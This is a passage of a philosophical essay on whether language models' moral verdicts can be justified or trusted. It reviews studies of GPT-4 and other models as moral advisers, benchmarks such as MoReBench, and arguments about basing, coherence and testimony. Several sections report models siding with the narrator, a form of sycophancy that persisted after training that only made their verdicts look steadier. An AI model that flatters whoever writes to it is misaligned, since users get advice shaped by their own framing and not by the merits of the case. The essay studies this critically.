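People can also judge moral advice without knowing who wrote it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 this way, though that model is now long out of date. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers selected a high-quality answer for each act, and 286 American adults then compared these answers with GPT-4's.

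The raters found GPT-4's answers more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with them more often. They saw no clear difference in compassion. Only seven had guessed that a machine wrote some of the answers. After the researchers revealed this, 80 percent of the raters correctly identified the machine's answer in more than half of the pairs.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. Its answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324. The student and GPT-4 both said the robbery was wrong. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A rater might have been right to prefer GPT-4's answer, but GPT-4's verdict was no truer than the student's.

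*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but no more or less nuanced.

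Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared GPT-4 with Appiah. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, so the model was unlikely to have seen his replies, and gave it one of his columns as a style guide. Their raters included MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy. On a seven-point scale, the raters found no significant difference in usefulness between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time.

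The experts preferred the model's advice to Appiah's 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 experts made the comparison. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 75 percent, so it doesn't show which advice experts prefer. They were also asked which advice was more useful, and advice can help someone deal with an angry sister without being right about who wronged whom.

Ratings are some evidence of quality, because people can often recognize a good argument that they could not have come up with. But they have to use their own moral views to rate advice as morally correct, so advice that fits those views will do well even if the views are mistaken, which is McGrath's problem again. Maier, one of the researchers who found that models are biased toward inaction, told Dolan that higher ratings don't mean the models' advice is "actually more sound".

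The ratings also depend on which cases are used. In the first of two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, 590 people compared responses by six models with the best responses from a group of laypeople. The cases came from published collections, and their moral issues were easy to see. On tasks such as identifying what mattered and weighing it, no model did significantly worse than the laypeople, and several did better. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. Several of the models did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered in these cases.

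Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment still shows how much a tester can help a model by leaving irrelevant details out of a case. A woman who writes to a model about the ten pounds may include the weather, her shopping list and a quarrel with her son, and the model has to work out which of these matter.

### Scoring the reasoning

Experts can score a model's reasoning without agreeing on the verdict. For the benchmark *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging responses to 1,000 dilemmas. Some criteria reward a response for identifying a relevant consideration or explaining how several interact, and others penalize harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A response scores 100 if it meets every positively weighted criterion and no negatively weighted ones, and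 0 if it does the reverse.

Another model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The researchers compared its decisions with those of human graders, using a measure that combines missed criteria with wrongly credited ones. Its lowest score across models and kinds of dilemma was 76 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much to run.

The researchers also had experts write essays defending opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. High-quality essays on the two sides had nearly the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers wanted this result because they think such dilemmas have more than one defensible conclusion. But it means a high score is no evidence that a verdict is true. Even if the woman should return the ten pounds, a model that argued well for keeping them would not get a lower score for reaching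 the wrong verdict.

Frontier models did worse on this benchmark than its makers had hoped. Zhu and Lazar think the test underestimated the models (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026). It compared the models' answers with philosophers' lists of what a good answer should contain, but a single answer is unlikely to include every relevant consideration and may be better for leaving some out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists these captured in 100 cases.

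| Model | Share of the philosophers' criteria captured by its list | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

This is good evidence that the models know which considerations philosophers think are relevant, but much weaker evidence that they reason well about them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and old model, captured more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though LLaMA's ordinary answers scored far lower. Listing considerations seems to be easy for almost any model. It would help to know how much of one philosopher's list a second philosopher, working alone, would capture.

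Zhu and Lazar argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good responses. It proposed changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. After 44 percent of the criteria were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models whose scores rose, and a model also did the grading. Models may share ideas about what a good moral analysis looks like, and those ideas could be wrong. The revised test also hardly distinguishes the models. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either the small model reasons about as well as GPT-5.4, or the test has become too easy to show a difference.

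Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without human answers to the same dilemmas, nobody can say whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a person would get. The experts' essays give a rough idea of how people would score. Even the good ones scored only about 0.54, but they were limited to around 500 words, and longer responses tend to score higher. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that their method can't establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its analysis.

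That gap matters in the case of the ten pounds. A model might list the same considerations a philosopher might: the shop's ownership of the money, the cashier's possible loss, the trouble of going back and the shop's responsibility for its own mistake. It would still have to weigh them against each other, and it could do this badly, or differently each time she asked.

### Stability without better judgment

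A developer might train a model to argue well in the hope of improving its verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They collected 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had the model write eight arguments about each from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. The model then compared the arguments in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and was trained to be more likely to produce the kinds of argument that won.

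The researchers measured the effects with other sets of cases. One test reversed the order of two options in ambiguous dilemmas. Another used ELEPHANT to measure how often the model sided with the narrator or accepted a doubtful assumption in the question. In a third, the model chose the moral of a fable from five options.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
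| Sided with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more decisive. It used words like "must" and "should" much more often, and the share of its advice that was indirect or hedged fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent. Its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, but about as much as before on who was telling the story. The flips fell by half, and so did the minimum error they guarantee, but the model may not have made fewer errors in total.

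The fable results are weak evidence that the model's judgment got worse, because identifying a fable's intended lesson is partly a reading test and doesn't require knowing whether the lesson is true. The results on siding with the narrator are more relevant, and they barely changed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model, and each version only once, but two variants of the training both produced stable verdicts and persistent sycophancy.

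Putting four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt made its verdicts more stable without training. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1 percent of its verdicts, and it sided with the narrator less often, in 26.8 percent of cases. But it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of posts, and treated 32 of 587 cases with an obvious answer as impossible to resolve, compared with 5 before.

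### Which process has to be reliable

Even if testers had all the right answers, they would still have to decide which verdicts to count together, because the process that produces each verdict belongs to many types. Philosophers call this the *generality problem* for reliabilism.

Suppose someone who knows all the answers tests a model on 1,000 moral questions, of which 800 are clear and 200 disputed. The model gets 784 of the clear ones and 110 of the disputed ones right. Half of the disputed questions come through an ordinary chat window, and the rest through an app that prompts the model to consider the other party's side before answering.

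| Process | Questions | True verdicts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on moral questions | 1,000 | 894 | 89.4% |
| The model on clear cases | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| The model on disputed cases | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Disputed cases, app prompt | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Disputed cases, ordinary chat | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The woman asks about her disputed case in the ordinary chat window. The process that produced the model's verdict is 89.4, 55 or 40 percent reliable, depending on how we describe it. A reliabilist would call the model's belief justified under the first description but not under the last. The first figure also depends on the mix of clear and disputed questions in the test. If there had been equal numbers of each, the same model would have answered 76.5 percent correctly.

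This happens in real tests too. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had Gemma-4 4B choose the better of two arguments on the same topic, for 15,000 pairs that people had already rated. The task did not involve moral verdicts, but the model's choices could be checked against the human ratings. When the model chose the same argument whichever order the two were shown in, it agreed with people 78.5 percent of the time. The figure was 93.3 percent for pairs where people strongly preferred one argument, and 55 percent where they were almost evenly divided.

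Choosing the narrowest description of the process doesn't help. If the software always picks the most probable word, a model will give the same verdict every time it receives the same message. The process "this model answering this message" is then either always right or always wrong. A belief would be justified if and only if it were true, so we could no longer say that the patient who relied on a careful pharmacist had a justified but false belief.

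A more sensible approach is to treat two processes as separate only if the difference between them affects how the model reaches its verdicts. By this standard, the app and the chat window involve different processes, because the app makes the model consider the other side, but answering on a Tuesday is the same process as answering on a Wednesday. Testers can often find out which differences matter by changing one thing at a time, which is much harder to do with people. The standard rules out some arbitrary descriptions, but it sets no minimum for how large an effect must be to create a new process, so a verdict may still have more than one reasonable reliability figure.

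### Whether self-agreement can show when to trust a model

A user can't look up whether a model answers her kind of question well, but she can ask the question several times. Models' verdicts flip more often on cases where repeated runs disagree, so she might trust a model only when its answers agree.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in ten wordings each. On 85 it gives the same verdict every time, and 68 of those verdicts are true. On the other 15 its verdicts are evenly split. A user who asks each question once can expect about 75 or 76 true answers. If she asks all ten wordings and accepts only unanimous verdicts, 80 percent of the verdicts she accepts will be true. The other 17 will be false, and nothing in the model's answers distinguishes them from the true ones. A bias toward inaction could produce errors like these by pushing the advice the same way in all ten wordings.

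In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, the study whose trolley experiment Himmelreich repeated, researchers asked OpenAI's o1-mini 1,000 times whether to pull the lever, and 99.2 percent of its answers were yes. Philosophers still dispute that question, and the model's consistency doesn't show whether it was almost always right or almost always wrong.

The comparison of arguments shows a similar limit. When people were almost evenly divided on a pair, Gemma-4 4B's choices agreed with theirs only slightly more often than chance, even when the model made the same choice in both orders. A larger version, Gemma-4 31B, was more useful because it chose consistently for 89 percent of all pairs, compared with 66.5 percent for the small one. But its consistent choices agreed with people's only slightly more often, 80.4 percent of the time compared with 78.5.

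Testers could use clear cases to check whether a model's verdicts are true more often when its answers about a case all agree than when they are divided. They would then have to assume that the same is true of disputed cases, which this check would not establish.

Self-agreement also becomes less informative once developers train for it. After such training, the model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues studied changed its verdicts less than half as often when the order of the options was swapped, but there was no sign that its judgment had improved. If it had not improved, its doubtful verdicts were still doubtful, but users were less likely to see the flips that could have led them to question those verdicts.

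The woman would learn more by varying something the model's makers have not trained it to ignore. She could describe the events once as herself and once as the cashier. If the model sides with whoever is writing, its answers will probably conflict, and she will know not to rely on either. If it says both times that she should return the money, she can rule out simple flattery, but she will still need to know whether its reasons are good.

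## Whether the verdicts rest on good reasons

A verdict can be true, and stay the same however someone words the question, without resting on a good reason. Imagine a juror who hears overwhelming evidence that a man stole a bicycle, but who finds him guilty only because she dislikes his tattoos. She is right, and she would reach the same verdict at a retrial. Like Alfred, who believed a claim because he liked the sound of it, she has excellent grounds for her belief but doesn't hold it because of them. Philosophers call the missing connection *basing*. On the usual view, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason helps to cause or sustain it.

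A model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that on forums where strangers judge one another, people who explain themselves at length usually turn out to be at fault, and a model has picked up this pattern. The woman writes six paragraphs about the ten pounds, and the model answers that she acted wrongly because her message is so long. If she did act wrongly, the verdict is true. It would also stay the same under any rewording of about the same length, so a test with paraphrases might never expose the problem. To find it, a tester would have to think of cutting the story to two sentences.

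A reliabilist would object that condemning people for writing at length produces many false verdicts. An evidentialist would say that the facts in the message support the verdict, but that the verdict isn't based on them. A coherentist might find that the verdict fits well with the model's other verdicts, but would have to add that this fit played no part in producing it.

### Moral performance and moral competence

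Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities draw a related distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). *Moral performance* is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Freire and colleagues explain that the terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used "competence" for the knowledge that underlies a speaker's use of language.

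Someone who is generally competent at judging can still base a particular belief on bad reasons. A juror who usually weighs evidence well might decide one case by the defendant's tattoos. Showing that a model is competent would therefore make it likely, but not certain, that a particular verdict rests on good reasons.

Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to showing that a model's verdicts rest on good reasons. One, which they call the *facsimile problem*, is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing text from its training. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a university where one of them works, models already know the standard test questions and the published commentary on them, so the researchers want new questions. A model is unlikely to have a stock answer to one of theirs, which involves artificial insemination and very complicated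 family relationships.

However, a model can reproduce text and also reason. A friend who tells the woman "it isn't yours" may be repeating what her mother used to say and still be applying the principle intelligently. A better sign of mere reproduction would be the model repeating the principle where it doesn't apply. A tester can look for this by varying the details of the story. Six details with four possibilities each give 4,096 versions, and no forum has discussed them all.

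Another obstacle is that many considerations, moral and nonmoral, bear on a case at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest test questions with replaceable details, some relevant and some not, so that testers can see which ones a model responds to. They want both adversarial tests, which try to catch a model guessing what the tester would like to hear, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. In the case of the ten pounds, a tester could vary relevant details, such as the sum, the cashier's permission and who bears the loss, and irrelevant ones, such as the weather and the length of the message.

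Such a test requires people to agree on which details matter, which is easier than agreeing on the verdict. People who disagree about whether the woman must go back would nearly all accept that the cashier's permission matters and the weather doesn't. But they might not agree on whether it matters that the shop made the mistake, and that is much of what they are arguing about.

The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism. Moral standards vary across cultures and areas of life, but people all over the world use the same models. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require a global initiative. A model that gave different verdicts in two countries could still be reliable. If customers and shops in one country customarily let each other keep small change, that custom is relevant to the case. The model's verdicts would be less justified if it had merely learned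 which answer each country's users preferred.

Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, has defended human moral beliefs against debunking arguments. He told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. He also said that nobody yet has tests for the capacity people assume when they speak of "moral expertise". The lack of tests is a good reason not to credit models with competence, but a weaker reason to conclude that they have none.

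### Reasonable verdicts instead of correct ones

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with some standard, such as the answers of paid volunteers. The three think such comparisons are usually a mistake. They argue that outside extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about moral questions, and nobody has a list of true answers. Combining many people's judgments doesn't produce such a list, because different methods give different results and the combined judgments may be inconsistent.

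To see how the inconsistency arises, suppose three people agree that the woman must return the ten pounds if and only if the money still belongs to the shop and returning it would be little trouble.

| | Still the shop's money? | Little trouble to return? | Must she return it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

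Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from the two together. A model that matched the majority on every question would give contradictory answers.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is *reasonable*, a standard they think people in a diverse society expect one another to meet. On their account, a reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes reasonable mistakes. They value reasonableness mainly because it helps people cooperate. Someone who knows which reasons a judge accepts can predict her decisions and take precautions where she tends to go wrong.

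This is a sensible standard for an adviser, but it is not the same as justification. Two models could meet all four conditions and give opposite verdicts about the ten pounds. If the question has a correct answer, one of them is wrong, and one might be far more reliable than the other across many such questions. The acceptable range also needs some basis, and majority opinion can be badly wrong.

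Snoswell and colleagues' condition about reasons is more useful here. They want a model's justifications to be the real grounds of its verdicts. Of the 69 papers, 33 had asked for justifications, but they found none that had tested whether this condition was met. They add that a justification is valuable only if the judge would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases, which testers can check. If a model's verdict is that the woman should return the money because it is still the shop's, the model should give that consideration weight when a bank credits her account by mistake. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably didn't produce the verdict.

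A judge with good reasons should also notice when she lacks a fact she needs. The model might, for example, ask the woman whether the cashier has to make up the missing money. Only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether models can recognize that they need more information.

### When someone else has picked out what matters

Almost all the tests in the survey used tidy cases, whose writers had already chosen the facts that matter. In experiments by Kilov and colleagues, several models did well on published cases but worse on new ones full of irrelevant details, which suggests how much this selection helps. The researchers note that writers make the relevant facts easier to spot by leaving out clutter, using words such as "steal" and "lie" that already carry a judgment, and ending with a question that presents the case as a dilemma. Readers also assume that anything a short story mentions is there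 for a reason.

The wording of a case matters when testing whether a model bases its verdict on good reasons. A model that reads "she stole ten pounds" can reach the right verdict from the word "stole", but the person who chose that word had already considered whose money it was. Only a description without such words would show whether the model can consider that itself.

The change was moderate. Kilov and colleagues had people compare pairs of responses and estimated a score *β* for each model, where the model's chance of beating the laypeople's response is 1/(1 + e^(−*β*)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying what mattered fell from 0.14 on the published cases to −0.35 on the new ones, which lowered its chance from about 53 to 41 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than laypeople on the new cases, but the other three models did not. No model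 did significantly worse at attaching reasons to the features it had identified or at drawing a conclusion from them.

The new cases included irrelevant details and used less loaded language than the old ones, and the models could not have seen them in training. The drop might therefore reflect either difficulty finding the relevant details or unfamiliarity with the cases. Testing the models on the same new cases with and without the irrelevant details would have separated these explanations.

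The second experiment also included professional philosophers, but the raters did not judge their responses significantly better than the laypeople's on any task. Either philosophical training doesn't help much with this kind of case, or ordinary raters don't recognize the help it gives. Both groups had an advantage over the models, because the researchers picked the best of several human responses to each case but used each model's first response.

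### Whether stated reasons produce the verdict

The reasons a model gives after its verdict may not have influenced that verdict, and some models' explanations even contradict their decisions. Reasons written before the verdict are more likely to affect it.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders. They gave dozens of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 kinds, some *consequentialist* (appealing to results, such as the number of lives saved) and others *deontological* (appealing to duties, rights or fairness, such as the equal worth of every person). Scores ranged from −1, when all the reasons were deontological, to 1, when all were consequentialist.

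| | Balance of reasons | Saved the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the decision | 0.05 | 79% |
| Reasons after the decision | 0.23 | 64% |

Samway and colleagues conclude that models favor duties when they reason before a decision and consequences when they explain it afterwards. On average, though, the earlier reasoning was almost evenly balanced between the two, so it favors duties only in comparison with the later explanations.

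Models that reasoned first gave fewer reasons about consequences, yet they saved the larger group more often. This mismatch is partly due to how the reasons were classified. An appeal to the equal worth of every life counted as deontological, but it is also a reason to save five people rather than one. Models that made this appeal more often also tended to save the larger group.

The order of the instructions changed the decisions, so reasoning first had some effect. But this doesn't show that the content of the reasons mattered, since writing anything relevant might have had the same effect. Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before a choice predicted it better than reasons given afterwards. They made this comparison across models, though, so it doesn't show that a particular reason produced a particular decision, and they don't claim that it does. A more direct test would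 be to edit the model's written reasoning before it reaches a verdict. If someone replaced "the money is still the shop's" with a remark about the weather and the verdict never changed, the original reason probably didn't affect the verdict.

For a coherentist, it matters which principles a model actually accepts, because its verdicts have to fit them. A model that defends saving five people by appealing to equal worth before the decision and to total benefit afterwards has not contradicted itself, since both principles support that choice. But the principles can conflict when a car must hit either one doctor or one criminal, because equal worth suggests choosing at random, while total benefit may favor sparing the doctor. If a model cited whichever principle suited the choice it had already made, its verdicts and principles would match in every response, but the match would not support the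 verdicts.

### Changing frameworks and contradicting oneself within one

Models also switch from one kind of moral consideration to another partway through their reasoning. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason about moral questions in four steps. Another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical frameworks: duty, consequences, virtue and two theories that base morality on agreement. The leading framework changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 percent of the time, and only 16 to 18 percent of responses kept the same leading framework throughout.

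These figures are far from random, though they sound chaotic. If each step had picked one of the five frameworks at random, the leading framework would have changed 80 percent of the time, and less than 1 percent of responses would have kept the same one throughout. The leading framework also typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a change of framework. In one step, the models were also told to consider several perspectives, which more or less encourages a change.

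A coherentist has little reason to object to these changes of framework. Someone can think that the woman should return the money because it belongs to the shop, because the cashier might suffer if she doesn't, and because an honest person would return it. These reasons belong to different theories, but they don't conflict unless the person giving them also thinks that only one of them ever matters. Three human raters found 94 percent of the changes they examined logically justified. They also scored responses at about 81 out of 100 for coherence, however often the framework changed.

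In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models matched the benchmarks' answers 60.8 percent of the time when they reasoned in steps and could mix frameworks, and 53.4 percent when they had to use only one. This is weak evidence that mixing improves moral judgment. The benchmarks record ordinary moral opinion, and few people follow a single framework, so a model that had to follow one would tend to match the benchmarks less often even if its verdicts were better.

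Huang and colleagues also found a more troubling result when they tried to talk two models out of their judgments. The models gave way, at least partly, in 88 percent of attempts when their responses had changed frameworks, compared with 68 percent when they had not. If several independent considerations had supported a verdict, an attack on one should have left the others intact. The result comes from only 40 responses, but it suggests that some of the considerations did little to support the verdicts.

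Contradictions within a single framework would be worse for a coherentist, because the same principle would then support opposite verdicts on the same facts. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum 2026) tested three fairly small models for such contradictions and reported rates of up to 78 percent. That figure comes from one case under one framework, where 7 of 9 pairs of responses conflicted. Across all four cases and three frameworks, the study's figures add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 percent.

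Even that is probably too high. In the case with the 78 percent rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shops. One version of the question added that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another added that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both then asked whether "this" was morally correct, so they stressed opposing duties and asked about opposite acts. In the pair that Nokhiz and colleagues analyze in detail, Llama first wrote that the answer depended on motives and consequences, and then that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic and counted them as conflicting because these conditions aren't equivalent, but a person could easily accept both.

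Coherentism also gives a model a way to respond to instability in its verdicts. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, discusses a version of reflective equilibrium in which moral judgments and principles must also fit background theories, including psychological ones. A theory of framing effects can then be a reason to give a judgment less weight. If a model could tell that its verdict about the ten pounds depended on the word "kept", the coherent response would be to become less confident in that verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) likewise proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison with people. But a set of judgments can meet structural conditions and still be badly mistaken, and critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that it may only make a person's initial prejudices more consistent.

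### The debunking argument

A model's judgments might fit together and respond to the considerations it treats as relevant, but one could still ask why it treats those considerations as relevant. This leads to a debunking argument against all its moral verdicts:

1. The text people wrote, together with the answers that raters and developers rewarded, explains a model's moral verdicts.
2. Nobody selected the text or the rewarded answers for moral truth.
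3. So if the verdicts are mostly true, that is luck.
4. Beliefs that are true only by luck are not justified.
5. So a model's moral verdicts do not express justified beliefs.

The third claim does not follow from the second, because something can be a good guide to the truth without anyone having selected it for that purpose. In dry regions, for example, wide tree rings indicate wet years, though nobody chose tree rings for their accuracy about past rainfall. The second claim is also partly false. Many people who argue about extra change are trying to work out what is right, and some give good reasons. Developers may also try to reward good moral answers, though raters can reward flattery too, and fine-tuning seems to have given one model its bias toward inaction.

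The argument is more convincing against particular verdicts. If a model recommends inaction only because training made it favor inaction, the cause of its verdict has nothing to do with the merits of the case. Showing that a verdict came from human writing does much less to undermine it, because human writing contains most of the good moral arguments anyone has thought of, as well as the bad ones.

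Human moral beliefs face the same charge. Children learn what their parents and teachers praise, and few grow up to reject all of it. The philosopher Sharon Street makes a similar argument about evolution, which favored moral attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. David Enoch replied that there may be a prearranged harmony between our moral beliefs and the moral facts. If survival is generally good, then evolution pushed people toward some moral truths by making them value what helps them survive. One could say something similar about models. If answers that help people live together are generally good, and raters tend to prefer them, then raters' preferences push models toward moral truths.

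Both replies explain why moral beliefs are reliable by assuming a moral claim that a sceptic will not grant. But the sceptic's argument would then count against people as well. To single out models, a critic needs a relevant difference between them and us. One possible difference is that a child who keeps a friend's toy sees the friend cry, while a model has only read about such things. That difference is real, but people also learn a great deal about cruelty and injustice from accounts of what others went through.

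### What a model could inherit from people

If people's moral beliefs are justified, a model might inherit some of that justification, as a student does from a textbook. *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* (Jones, 2025) examines the view that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. On this view, when someone tells you that an act is wrong, you have some justification for believing it unless you have reason to doubt it. Jones argues only that the view deserves to be taken seriously, not that it is true.

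Jones points out that young children reasonably believe a teacher who tells them that Jupiter is the largest planet, though they know nothing about the teacher's reliability. Moral education works largely through telling too, as when a parent says that pulling the cat's tail is cruel. The view also predicts that there will be no moral prodigies. Some children do advanced mathematics, but none has written a great work of moral philosophy, which would be puzzling if moral truths were available to anyone who thought hard enough. (A simpler explanation might be that moral wisdom takes experience of life.)

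The obvious objection is that the first person to call something wrong could not have learned it from anyone. Jones replies that a speaker doesn't have to know something, or even be justified in believing it, to pass it on. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately, and her students come to know that it is true. Jones concludes that the first speaker only had to be reliable, and that every theory of moral knowledge has to explain how people came to be reliable about morality.

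A model's training text contains far more moral testimony than anyone could hear in a lifetime, but learning to predict testimony is different from trusting it. A model also learns to predict what swindlers and fictional murderers say, and nobody thinks this gives it reason to believe them. Training on written principles looks more like a parent's instruction, because it is meant to make the model follow those principles.

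Jones's argument also concerns whether someone has justification for a belief, not whether the belief is based on it. The juror had justification too. Even if a million people have told the model that money paid by mistake still belongs to the payer, the model's verdict isn't well-founded if that verdict depends instead on the length of the message.

Jones discusses another worry, *justification laundering*. Suppose someone with no grounds for a claim tells it to a friend, who later repeats it to him. On this view, he would now seem to be justified in believing the claim. Jones replies that coherentism has similar problems, but that doesn't make the result more acceptable. Laundering could easily happen with models, since people post models' answers online and developers train later models on text from the internet. An unsupported verdict could then appear in a later model's training data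 as if many people had reached it independently.

Hila gives a more cautious account of inheritance, in which models transmit what people have already worked out but have no access to the reasons for it. Commuters who cross a bridge rely on engineers who understand why it stands, and Hila thinks most of what anyone knows depends on such chains. Someone in the chain must have grasped the reasons, and a model's output can be no better than the material it learned from. Jones allows testimony to create justification that the speaker lacked, but on Hila's account a model can only pass on justification already present in that material.

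In ethics, nobody has a role quite like the engineer's, so Hila's account works best where people largely agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's judgments of real dilemmas when there was a strong consensus. When people disagreed, the models did not reflect the range of their judgments and used a narrower set of values to explain their own. So even as transmitters, models seem to lose some of the reasons people had.

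### Whether rewording breaks the inheritance

A model that passes on the prevailing view in its training text is less useful if its verdicts change with the wording of the question, but they may still be worth consulting. Suppose the prevailing view is true on a share *s* of some set of yes-or-no questions, and the model reports that view with probability *t*. If the model is equally likely to misreport true and false views, the chance that its verdict is true is *st* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*). The second term counts the cases where the model misreports a false view and so gives a true verdict.

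If *s* is 0.9 and the model always matches the prevailing view, 90 percent of its verdicts are true. Now suppose that 20 percent of its verdicts flip between two equally common wordings. One verdict in each of those pairs departs from the prevailing view, so *t* is at most 0.9, and at most 82 percent of the model's verdicts are true. If *t* falls to 0.5, the model is right half the time, however reliable its sources were. Instability therefore gradually reduces the reliability a model inherits from its sources, and a model that rarely flips could keep most of it.

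This calculation treats a flip as a failure to pass on a view that prevails in the text. That is fair if a model wavers about torturing children, but there may be no prevailing view about the ten pounds. "I kept it" might lead the model to write what strict people say about keeping other people's money, and "I did not go back" might lead it to write what easygoing people say about small mistakes by shops. It would then have passed on both opinions accurately, and the wording would only have determined which one the woman heard. In that case the model inherits good grounds for believing that people disagree about the ten pounds, but not for either verdict. To have grounds for a verdict, it would need to weigh the considerations on both sides and give them the same weight whichever way she told the story.

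## Whether a person can be justified in believing what a model says about right and wrong

The woman with the ten pounds wants to know whether to believe the model's answer. That is a different question from whether the model is justified, since she could learn from it even if it believes nothing, just as she could learn the temperature from a thermometer. A model might also reach a justified verdict by working out carefully whose money it was, but a user who knows that models often reverse such verdicts, and can't tell how this one was reached, would still have reason to doubt it.

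### Testimony or a reading

When a friend tells the woman that she acted wrongly, the friend is giving testimony, and the woman can take the friend's word for it. A thermometer reading isn't testimony, so she has to interpret it using what she knows about thermometers.

Words can be readings too. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes a parrot that someone has trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, because the squawks and the red things reliably go together, but the parrot hasn't told her anything. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the outputs of AI are like these squawks. Their argument comes to this:

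1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it, which includes being ready to defend it with reasons and to act on it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So their outputs justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

Brandom supports the first step with the example of a two-year-old who says the house is on fire but doesn't try to grab a favorite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to, and so can't really mean them. For the second step, Sparrow and Flenady hold that only something capable of remorse and punishment can be responsible, but the rest of their argument depends only on the conclusion that models can't be responsible, which most writers on the subject accept.

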